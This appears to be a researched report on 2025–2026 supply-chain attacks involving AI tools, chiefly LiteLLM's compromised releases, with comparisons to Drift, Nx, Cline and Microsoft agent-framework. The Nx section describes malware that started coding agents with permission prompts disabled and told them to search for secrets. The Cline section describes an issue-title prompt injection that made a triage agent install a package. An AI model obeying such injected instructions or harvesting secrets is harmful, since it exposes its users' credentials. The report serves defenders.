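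The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after it leaked. The key worked throughout that period, so the attacker could have found it at any time between May and that morning. The platform accepted the key from an outside internet address, so anyone who had it could use it. The key gave access to only one deployment of a tool that The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) calls experimental. It did not by itself allow anyone to change LiteLLM's code or publish a release.

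### The owner's token

On the day of the leak, LiteLLM published a blog post about a background agent it had built to cover 30% of its backlog. Such agents submit their work as pull requests, so the platform needed a GitHub token.

The company gave the agents a GitHub CLI OAuth token, which GitHub's command-line tool obtains when a person logs in. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization rather than to a service account for the agents, and nobody had narrowed its scope. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token gave them the owner's rights over every repository, including the right to switch off the rules that protect the code. A token limited to the agents' task would have given the attacker much less access.

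With the master key, the attacker could extract this token from the platform without having to mislead any agent.

The key was flagged in May but left working until October, which let the attacker into the agent platform. The intrusion endangered everyone who installs LiteLLM because the platform held the owner's token. If it had held a weak token, the same mistake would have exposed only an experimental system and perhaps some unfinished pull requests. The Vanguard USA therefore overstates what the key could do when it concludes that the key "was enough".

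### Two more tokens from the build system

The attacker next stole the GitHub CLI tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on Saturday, 10 October, the attacker pushed commits to throwaway branches in two repositories, BerriAI/litellm and BerriAI/litellm-auto. The commits triggered workflows on GitHub's build service that collected the tokens and sent them to an address on webhook.site, a public service that records whatever it receives. A few minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both runs.

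Throwaway branches suited this purpose because branch protection, which restricts changes to important code, usually covers only named branches such as main. Someone with write access can typically create a new branch, add a changed workflow and have the build service run it with the repository's secrets. GitHub lets administrators restrict secrets to jobs from approved branches. In this case, a job from a branch only seconds old must have been able to read the two engineers' tokens, and the build machine could send them to any outside address.

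The attacker now held three identities, each with a token that the engineer's ordinary work might have produced. Nobody cut off that access in the eleven days before the malicious release.

### The lookalike repository

On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker used the owner's token to override branch protection and alter the release pipeline. LiteLLM's first notice gives the time of the compromise as 4 a.m. Pacific time. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report based on the company's notice, the attacker force-pushed a changed workflow. The new workflow took the source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.

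Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39. Seven minutes later the pipeline published the matching images on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. At 11:53 the attacker began deleting the records of the staging and production runs. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), one stolen account changed the pipeline and triggered the release, another approved it, and the third deleted the records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

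### Why the signatures were valid

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its images. None of these measures failed technically. An image signature proves that someone with access to the signing key produced the image, and the pipeline had that access. Trusted publishing lets PyPI verify that an upload comes from the workflow the project named, as this one did. Neither measure checks whether the workflow fetched the right source code.

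Trusted publishing made the attack harder. In March the attackers uploaded their packages directly with stolen credentials, while in October the attacker had to alter a protected workflow and get a release approved. But the October release was also more convincing. A careful user could have noticed that the March versions had no matching release on GitHub, whereas 1.107.0 had an official source tag, and the code under that tag was clean. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company, found the malware by comparing the tagged source with the package on PyPI, which contained three additional files.

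Because the attacker controlled the pipeline, the October attack also produced malicious versions of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which the March attack had not affected. LiteLLM had made its Docker version tags immutable, which prevents someone from redirecting an old version to new code, as the attackers had done with Trivy's tags. But this didn't protect against a malicious new version, and tags such as "latest", which have to move with each release, moved to the malicious image.

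Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed the lookalike repository as the source, so the substitution was detectable. A program could have rejected the image by comparing that name with the correct one. Checking only for a valid signature would not have caught the substitution, and a person reading the records might well have missed the hyphen.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. In November it switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline obtains a short-lived certificate for each signature, so there is no stored key for an attacker to copy and use elsewhere. Keyless signing would probably not have prevented the malicious October release, because the attacker ran the project's own pipeline, which would have obtained a valid certificate.

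### The approval rule that changed that week

LiteLLM's release process normally required an authorized engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account worked only from one physical device in the company's office, a laptop according to IT-Administrator. Stolen tokens alone could not meet this requirement.

Early in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the rule to publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. Jensen and Wang write that any two engineers could then trigger and approve a release. IT-Administrator describes a narrower exception, meant to let two engineers deliver fixes to customers every day. That may have been the purpose, but the attacker benefited from the broader permission that Jensen and Wang describe.

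A two-person rule protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but it offers little protection if the same intruder can take both accounts. LiteLLM said in its notice of 21 October that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", but its later analysis makes the controls look much less independent. The owner's token overrode branch protection and gave access to the build system from which the attacker took the other two tokens. Once the office device was no longer part of the process, every remaining barrier depended on the owner's token.

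The old rule might not have stopped the release, because the attacker may have been able to remove it with the owner's token. GitHub administrators can usually change who has to approve a deployment, and the attacker had already overridden branch protection. Still, the attacker had owner-level access from 10 October but published nothing until a day or two after LiteLLM relaxed the rule, which suggests that the rule was an obstacle. An attacker who could read the company's private repositories may have noticed the change and taken the opportunity. The timing could also be a coincidence, or the attacker may have needed the time to prepare the malware.

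LiteLLM had made the exception to release faster. On 2 November it announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. If customers can stay on a supported version for longer, LiteLLM should be under less pressure to make such exceptions.

### How long the release was available

| Channel | Available from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
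| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 | About 13:51 | About 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

These times come from LiteLLM. Wiz, a cloud security company, puts the PyPI quarantine at 13:20, which makes no practical difference. On Docker Hub, four tags pointed to the malicious image: v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. An operator whose systems fetched "main-stable" at each restart could therefore have received the malware without deciding to upgrade.

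Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after the upload. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) claims that several security companies had spotted it within six minutes. Both can be true if automated scanners flagged the package before a person confirmed and reported the finding. PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes after Machluf's report, compared with 73 minutes in March. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) went online at 13:41, while Docker Hub was still distributing the malicious image.

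LiteLLM says that customers on its private enterprise release and everyone who stayed on an earlier version were not affected. GMO Flatt Security says that users of its package filter were not affected either, because the filter holds back new PyPI releases for three days. The company is describing its own product, but its claim is consistent with the times in the table.

On 27 October LiteLLM announced a private registry for fixes to the most severe vulnerabilities, which opened on 12 November. Organizations with access will receive those fixes first, and users of the public package will wait longer for them. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into a working exploit, which is a different danger from the one in October.

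### What the malware took

The attacker placed the malware in files that Python runs at startup and did not change LiteLLM's application code. One was a .pth file like the one used in March. Another was sitecustomize.py, which Python looks for by name each time it starts.

ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) summarizes GMO Flatt Security's analysis of the credential stealer, which had about 1,200 lines of code and 16 collection modules. Its targets included cloud accounts, remote-login keys, browser passwords and package registry tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent the data to a domain that differed from LiteLLM's own only in its ending. It also set a marker that prevented it from running twice at once, so victims in October could not rely on a flood of processes to reveal it, as had happened with the March malware.

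Help Net Security reports that the stealer's targets included the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On a machine that ran a LiteLLM gateway, it also tried to read the provider keys and model settings in the gateway's database.

The attacker tried some of the stolen keys the same day. The malware could check whether an Amazon Web Services (AWS) credential worked and which account it belonged to. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours, the attacker had started checking which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access. The Vanguard USA relays this finding from The Record, a news site. Wiz connects the pattern with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at the account owner's expense.

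If the four and a half hours began when the package appeared on PyPI, the attacker was testing keys by about 16:10 UTC. The registries had removed the release by then, but that did not protect people who had already installed it. A company that revoked its keys as soon as it read about the attack the next morning would have been too late to prevent these first tests. The finding shows that the attacker tried the keys, but not how many worked or what the attacker did with them afterwards.

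A second program remained on infected machines. Every hour it read a server address from a file on GitHub, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. Replacing the stolen credentials on an infected machine was unsafe until this program was removed, because the attacker could have used it to collect the new ones. LiteLLM advised users not to start Python or its installer, pip, to look for the package, because that would run the malware again. It advised them to delete the files from the command line first, preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2, and then replace their credentials.

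### The explanation that LiteLLM replaced

LiteLLM said at 20:30 UTC on the day of the attack that it believed it had identified the attack chain, but two days later Jensen and Wang published a different one.

| | Notice of 21 October | Analysis of 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An internal LiteLLM deployment exposed to the internet, probably through a recently patched vulnerability | The Agent Platform, with the master key leaked in May |
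| Where the tokens came from | The logs of that deployment | The platform itself for the owner's token, build workflows for the other two |
| Tokens stolen | GitHub CLI tokens of three engineers | The same |

The first explanation was a reasonable guess. Investigators had found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in the internal deployment. They had also seen that Claude Code in certain situations includes the user's GitHub CLI token in the body of a response, and a gateway that records complete responses then writes the token into its logs. There had been related faults in LiteLLM's software before. In March the company disclosed a logging bug that could write users' API keys into its records in plain text, and in April it reported a vulnerability in the code that verifies API keys.

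The later analysis revises the explanation of where the stolen tokens came from, but not their number or kind, or the description of the release itself. Neither the logs nor the suspected vulnerability now explains the theft. The unexpected account is not part of the 23 October timeline, and it may or may not have belonged to the same intruder. LiteLLM's observation about Claude Code is still a warning to anyone whose gateway logs complete responses, even if nobody used such a log in this attack.

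LiteLLM left the original notice online, marked parts of it as inaccurate or incomplete, and named the analysis of 23 October as the authoritative record. By then, Help Net Security and IT-Administrator had reported the first explanation. A defender who relied on those reports would have sensibly patched the gateway and searched its logs, but would not have looked for an old key that someone had forgotten to revoke.

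From the first day, LiteLLM set out to revoke or replace every authentication token in the organization, including those for outside services, so its response did not depend on identifying the cause correctly right away. If it had replaced only the three stolen tokens and closed the deployment it suspected, the master key would still have worked.

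## Five more incidents compared, 2025–2026

In both LiteLLM attacks, someone stole the means to publish a trusted package and used it to spread a credential stealer. Neither attack required an AI agent to make a mistake. Five other incidents between August 2025 and November 2026 similarly relied on stolen access, but they involved agents in different ways. Some agents held the credentials that the attackers wanted, some searched for secrets using instructions in the malware, and one exposed a project's release keys to anyone who could write to it.

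### The keys that a chatbot held

Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought the AI chatbot company Drift in 2024. According to The Record, Drift's customers typically connect the chatbot to other systems, including Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so a thief who reached its token store could access many companies' accounts without breaching the companies themselves.

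According to the company's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* points out that Salesloft did not say how the intruder got into the GitHub account. It is also unclear how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. The repositories may have contained a cloud key, or one of the new workflows may have had access to one, but both are guesses.

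Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's threat intelligence group report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They believe the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The records the attacker queried included support cases, where customers sometimes paste keys when they ask for help.

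On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft then believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, after finding that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens nearly three weeks after the attacker first used them, and advised Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as compromised.

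Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though the attacker may have taken data from fewer. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any AWS keys or passwords the attacker had already found in the exported data, so each customer had to search its own records for those and revoke them separately.

Drift was useful to the attacker because so many companies had given it access to their data. The attacker never needed to talk to the chatbot or mislead it, and any other product with the same tokens would have been just as useful.

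### Codex logins stolen by a working tool

In 2026 someone altered codexui-android, a tool that had worked as intended, to steal refresh tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attack targeted the agent's login, as the earlier one had targeted Drift's tokens, but the theft happened on the users' side rather than in a central store.

The tokens reportedly do not expire, so removing the tool would not have ended the thief's access. The victim would also have had to get the stolen token revoked.

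A user who tested the tool before the change would have found nothing wrong with it. Ordinary monitoring might not have helped much either, because a companion tool for Codex can have a legitimate reason to use the Codex login.

### Malware that gave orders to coding agents

The attack on Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects, began with a GitHub workflow that handled outsiders' pull requests unsafely, much like the one at Trivy. The workflow passed a pull request's title to a command line without sanitizing it. The attacker used this flaw to steal Nx's npm publishing token and, on 26 August 2025, released malicious versions of Nx that stayed available for several hours.

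A script in the packages ran on installation and collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets. If the machine had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, the script started it with its permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the disk for files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository that it created in the victim's GitHub account.

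This attack combined the code route with the instruction route. The malware already ran with the user's rights, so the agents gave it no new access, but they saved the attacker from listing every place where a secret might be. They were also less predictable than ordinary code, since a model could refuse the request or search badly. The script that attackers put into Trivy seven months later used a fixed list and needed no model.

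Permission prompts offered little protection because the malware started the agent and chose its settings. If the models had refused every request, the attacker would have lost part of the search but kept the tokens that the script collected by itself.

### An issue title that could reach Cline's release keys

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to their GitHub repository to answer new issues. It started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, and it could run commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, so a stranger could use the title to instruct Claude to install a malicious package.

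Adnan Khan, a security researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan, found the weakness later that month and explains it in *Clinejection*. He tested it in his own copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, and the model installed his test package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

The agent could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub's build service lets workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, a store of files kept to save time on later runs. Cline's nightly release job loaded its dependencies from that cache and had the tokens for publishing Cline. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could push the genuine files out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. The next nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing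 tokens.

Cline used separate tokens for its nightly releases, but a nightly token could also publish a regular release. The two editor extension stores tied each token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and regular versions shared a package.

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January. He followed up by email and direct message over the next five weeks, received only a ticket number that appeared to be automatic, and published his findings on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, confirms that the company did not act on the report until then. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the disclosure and started to rotate its credentials.

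### The token that Cline thought it had revoked

Someone may already have stolen the tokens by that time. Khan had noticed strange failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the pattern left by his own published tool for testing cache attacks. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. He passed the warning to Cline, which replied the next day that it had rotated all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked.

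That was wrong about npm, because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token during the rotation and left the exposed one active. Rizwan writes that the team then checked the organization's management page on npm, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Cline had checked its work, unlike LiteLLM with its leaked master key, but it relied on that page instead of trying the old token.

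At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change besides the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Its editor extensions were not affected.

Rizwan explicitly connects the weakness in the issue agent to the exposure of the token. The evidence is good but indirect. He describes how an attacker could get from an issue title to the publishing credentials and reports that someone used one of those credentials, but he gives no direct trace of the theft. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious way in for whoever tampered with the cache, but says it is unclear whether they used it. The Hacker News goes further than either, writing that the attack happened exactly as Khan had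 outlined.

StepSecurity, a supply-chain security company, counted about 4,000 downloads of the altered version, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline considers the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, agrees and adds that the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. That assessment is fair, but the impact depended entirely on what the attacker chose to install, and the attacker could have used the same token to distribute a credential stealer.

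Cline had told Khan that its regular releases needed a maintainer's approval. This rule applied to the project's own release workflow and could not stop someone with a valid npm token from uploading a package directly.

### Two releases of agent-framework in 33 minutes

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source Python toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Read's analysis for Wiz, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), puts the upload of version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and of version 1.26.2 at about 21:08. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that PyPI had already quarantined the first version when the attacker uploaded the second, so the quarantine stopped downloads of that version but didn't prevent the attacker from publishing another.

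Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* estimates that both versions were gone by about 21:20, while Read gives about 21:30. Either way, the episode lasted less than an hour.

Both versions used a startup hook, as the LiteLLM malware had. They also installed Microsoft's genuine core package, which kept programs built with the toolkit working normally. In the second version, the attacker restored a file altered in the first and moved the malicious code to files with new names. A defender who searched only for the first version's file names would have missed the second.

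KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports Endor Labs' view that the attacker wrote the stealer mainly for automated build systems. What it collected supports this view. It took Azure settings, registry and GitHub credentials, and secrets from the environments of up to 300 other processes. It also searched for variables with OPENAI in their names, so it could take an agent's model key. It searched for the word AGENT too, but that probably had nothing to do with AI, because Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, uses the word for the program that runs a build job.

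This attack is relevant because the toolkit's users build AI agents, and their machines are likely to hold the credentials those agents use. No agent took part in the attack.

The stealer sent everything it collected in one request to a free address on webhook.site, the public service that also received engineers' stolen tokens in the October attack on LiteLLM. Read found that the address had captured at most 50 requests. These may have come from fewer machines, since the stealer could run again whenever Python restarted. But each request could contain every secret the stealer had found on a machine.

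### Requests for new tokens

The code in agent-framework copied the keys it found, as an ordinary credential stealer does, but it also requested new ones from cloud services. Such requests can work even on a machine with no stored password.

| Service that the malware asked | Version | What a token could open | What analysts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's identity services for machines and applications | Both | Storage, key vaults, AI services and other Azure resources, if the machine's role allows it | No confirmation that Azure issued a token |
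| Azure DevOps | Both | Azure access, after an exchange | The request was reportedly malformed and would have failed |
| GitHub's build service | 1.26.2 only | Azure access, after an exchange | No confirmation that GitHub issued a token |

The exchange is standard for workload identity tokens, and it works if the company has configured Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, to trust the job. The malware would have sent out any token it received along with the other data it stole, and the attacker could have made the exchange elsewhere.

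Such tokens often last only minutes, so the attacker would have had to act quickly. 24 часа's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, quotes researchers at OpenSourceMalware as saying that even short-lived tokens are useful to a thief who collects them immediately. That is true in principle, but nobody has shown that the attacker obtained a working token here, let alone used one before it expired. StepSecurity stresses that the code only attempted the requests.

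The security company JFrog made the finding about Azure DevOps, and KBY Technologies reports it third-hand from a Cloud Security Alliance note. Even if the request failed, the stealer could still copy the pipeline's own access token when an Azure DevOps job passed it to a build step through an environment variable.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". He meant that replacing stored keys is not enough if malicious code can keep requesting tokens. StepSecurity adds that replacing the keys does not cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. A victim therefore also has to review which jobs and machines may request tokens, and what those tokens give access to.

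### Conflicting accounts of Microsoft's breach

Microsoft has not explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. It told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". The Finnish magazine ETN reports in *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* that the toolkit's repository was still closed at the end of November and that Microsoft could not say when it would reopen.

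The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organization. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа repeats this as the established cause, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed it. The 24 часа headline also attributes the attack on Microsoft to Chinese hackers using AI agents. The article connects those hackers only with a break-in at a university server, so the headline seems to combine two separate stories.

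Read found signs that the attacker uploaded the package directly to PyPI. Microsoft's repository had no matching release and no malicious code in its main branch. Version 1.26.1 also came in only one file format and still depended on the old core package, whereas genuine releases come in two formats, together with a new version of the core. This looks more like the March attack on LiteLLM than the October one, in which the attacker ran the project's own release pipeline.

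SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) adds that one maintainer account was created on the day of the attack. OX Security, however, believes that the attacker uploaded the second version through Microsoft's official PyPI account. If the attacker used a new maintainer account, someone with sufficient rights must have added it to the project, and it is still unclear how the attacker got those rights.

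A direct upload doesn't rule out The Register's explanation. An intruder with administrator rights on GitHub might have found a PyPI token there, or changed a workflow to reveal one. A thief could also have taken a PyPI login from an employee's laptop without accessing GitHub. Attackers had published a malicious version of another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May after stealing its PyPI token, but Read has not linked the two incidents.

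### The five cases side by side

| Case | Way in | Credential that carried the attack on | The agent's part | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, by an unknown route | Customers' OAuth tokens | Target: the chatbot's tokens opened customers' data | GitHub access March–June; known data theft 8–18 August |
| Nx, August 2025 | A flaw in a GitHub workflow | npm publishing token | Tool: malware told coding agents to search for secrets | Several hours |
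| Cline, February 2026 | Probably text in a GitHub issue | npm publishing token | Entry point: the issue agent could run a stranger's commands | Weakness open for 50 days; altered release available for about 8 hours |
| codexui-android, 2026 | A change to a working tool | Codex refresh tokens | Target: the tool stole the agent's login | Stolen tokens reportedly do not expire |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown publishing access to PyPI | None in the attack; the package is a toolkit for building agents | Less than an hour |

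The durations measure different things. The agent-framework incident has the shortest because its figure counts only the minutes when people could download the malicious versions, although a key stolen then could work for months. The Drift attacker was in Salesloft's GitHub account months before the known thefts from customers began.

A model that resisted every malicious instruction would probably have closed the suspected way into Cline. At Nx, it would have disrupted part of the search but not stopped ordinary code from stealing tokens. It would have made no difference in the other three cases, where the attackers did not need a model to do anything. Work on prompt injection addresses a real weakness, but most of the failures in these incidents were in how companies and developers stored, limited and revoked credentials.

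These five cases cannot show how common each kind of attack is, so the two that targeted an agent's credentials do not imply that 40% of attacks do. The cases are in the table because someone detected them, reported them and linked them to AI, and because they differ from one another. The table omits undetected attacks and failed attempts. Much of the evidence comes from the breached companies or from security companies that sell protection against such breaches. For agent-framework, the most important fact, how the attacker got in, is still unknown.

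## Counts of exposure: downloads, stolen data and leaked keys

Some counts cover many incidents. PyPI logs every download, security companies have obtained data that TeamPCP stole in March 2026, and researchers have searched thousands of agent skills for leaks. But most of these counts don't measure actual harm. People can download a package without installing it, malware in an installed package may find no keys, and thieves may never use the keys they steal.

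### Downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases

FutureSearch searched PyPI's public logs and counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March. PyPI counted more than 119,000. PyPI's total is better because FutureSearch stopped counting after 46 minutes, which it mistook for the full time the versions were available. *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026), which the security company Sonatype published on the day of the attack, also supports the longer period given by PyPI.

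People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. PyPI used this rate to work out that 40 to 50% of installations during the attack took whichever version was newest. FutureSearch also checked the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency and found that 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. Most had set only a minimum version. This share is probably higher than PyPI's because lock files overrode many of these loose requirements. It also counts obscure packages and popular frameworks equally.

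FutureSearch is wrong to count each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by the installer pip as an infected environment. A build service that starts each job in an empty container downloads the package again every time, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Researchers also download malware to inspect it, as McMahon did. According to a post in *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, mirrors of PyPI also inflate download counts by automatically copying every package. Mirrors probably had little effect here, because pip and a newer installer, uv, made nearly 99% of the downloads of 1.82.8, and mirroring software usually identifies itself by its own name.

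Download counts can also understate infections, because a company may download a package once into an internal cache and install it on many machines. FutureSearch's estimate also leaves out 8,901 downloads by uv, although the startup hook would have affected those machines too. For the 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, however, the malware ran only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy, so many of those installations were probably harmless. The true number of infected machines could therefore be higher or lower than 23,142.

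Help Net Security's report on the October attack gives no download count for the malicious version, 1.107.0, but quotes Socket's figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. At that rate, PyPI would have delivered roughly 240,000 copies of all versions in the 1 hour and 44 minutes before the quarantine. Only some of these can have been the malicious version, since many users stay on older versions. The estimate excludes downloads of the malicious Docker images.

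Some published estimates don't match the figures they are based on. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates "hundreds of thousands of automated installs" from 3.4 million downloads a day and a 40-minute window. Those figures give about 94,000 downloads, including the safe versions.

### What was in the stolen archive

In August 2026 two security companies published counts of the data stolen in March. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB compressed archive of 433,909 files. The company linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. A dump is a copy of the variables and settings the malware found while a job was running.

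CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) relays the claim that the attack affected all those pipelines. But the pipeline figure is almost identical to Hudson Rock's count of files, and SOCRadar describes the same total as captured files. A pipeline that runs 50 times can leave 50 files, so the number of affected pipelines must be much smaller.

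The close match also suggests that both companies analysed the same stolen collection. If so, their counts are not independent evidence of its contents, although TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* presents Hudson Rock's research as corroborating CloudSEK's. CloudSEK is more careful than some of the coverage. SecurityWeek quotes its warning to readers that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every listed organization or stole every credential.

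Much of the archive predates the malicious LiteLLM versions and most likely came from the poisoned Trivy scanner. SOCRadar examined records of when the malware first collected data from each of 2,188 organizations. For 2,085 of them (95%), this was before 24 March, the day the attackers published those versions. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers began redirecting Trivy's version tags.

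GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) therefore mistakenly attributes all 118,829 dumps to "one 40-minute window". The other 103 organizations in SOCRadar's records are not a count of LiteLLM's victims either, because some may have run an infected copy of Trivy on 24 March, and a company that had already lost data through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM.

It is also hard to tell whose data is in a dump. SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, 39% as medium and 6% as low, after rounding. In one example from Hudson Rock, a job's author had a SiriusXM email address, but the job ran on the servers of AdsWizz, a subsidiary. Many other dumps contain working passwords and cloud keys but no company name, domain or email address, so the totals leave out the owners of those keys and nobody can warn them.

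A match does not mean that the archive holds an organization's secrets. Volkswagen appears in SOCRadar's records with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. A large number of secrets can also mislead, since one organization's 3,459 came from only six files. Counting how many organizations exposed each kind of credential is more informative.

| Credential | Organizations | Share of 2,188 |
|---|---|---|
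| Signed login tokens (JWTs) and other authentication tokens | 1,001 | 46% |
| Private keys | 481 | 22% |
| AWS access keys | 321 | 15% |
| GitLab tokens | 309 | 14% |
| GitHub tokens of the older, broader type | 184 | 8% |
| OpenAI API keys | 157 | 7% |
| Docker tokens | 55 | 3% |

Keys for AI models were a small part of what the attackers took. An OpenAI key in a build job shows the job could call a model, but not that the organization ran an agent.

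Hudson Rock, CloudSEK and SOCRadar all sell services that warn companies about stolen credentials, so they benefit from large totals and from the label "AI breach". Hudson Rock has also added the archive to its commercial platform. SOCRadar's finding about the dates is more credible than most because it weakens the LiteLLM headline and fits Aqua's timeline for Trivy. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, provided the closest thing to an outside check on the contents when he tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked. His test supports the authenticity of those keys but not the number of organizations.

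FutureSearch's download count is easier to verify, because anyone can run the same search on PyPI's public logs.

### Stolen keys in use and for sale

Beaumont's test came months after the theft. TechRadar reports that the affected organization insisted it had rotated the keys. Like LiteLLM's leaked master key, these keys still worked after an attempted clean-up, but two cases don't show how often this happens. Measuring the rate would require testing a fixed sample of leaked keys repeatedly.

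There is good evidence that attackers used some of the credentials stolen in March. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission AWS account. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data from it. SOCRadar also says that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one Vect ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* links six well-known breaches to the campaign but describes the routes it reconstructed only as likely.

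Comparing the few confirmed cases with the more than 2,000 exposed organizations is an unreliable way to estimate how many stolen keys thieves use, because a login with a valid key looks like normal activity and victims seldom publish how an intruder got in. In October the attacker was fast and selective. Help Net Security writes that after testing stolen AWS keys for access to AI models, the attacker listed the users, roles and access keys in a small number of accounts.

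SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of compressed data from the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks and a third TeamPCP operation. That is close to the size of the archive Hudson Rock examined, so the seller probably had the whole collection. Vect's operators announced an alliance with TeamPCP in late March, and in April they gave members of the criminal forum BreachForums access to their ransomware programme. Stolen credentials could therefore reach people who had no part in the theft.

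The Telegram offer is evidence of a general trade in stolen credentials. It covered everything that was stolen, so it doesn't show that buyers wanted model access in particular or what they would pay for it. The October tests of AI access are better evidence of demand, but the attacker may have wanted to run the models rather than resell access to them.

### Leaks from agent skills

Incident data covers only people whom an attack reached. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a random sample of 17,022 skills, drawn from all 170,226 that were on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026.

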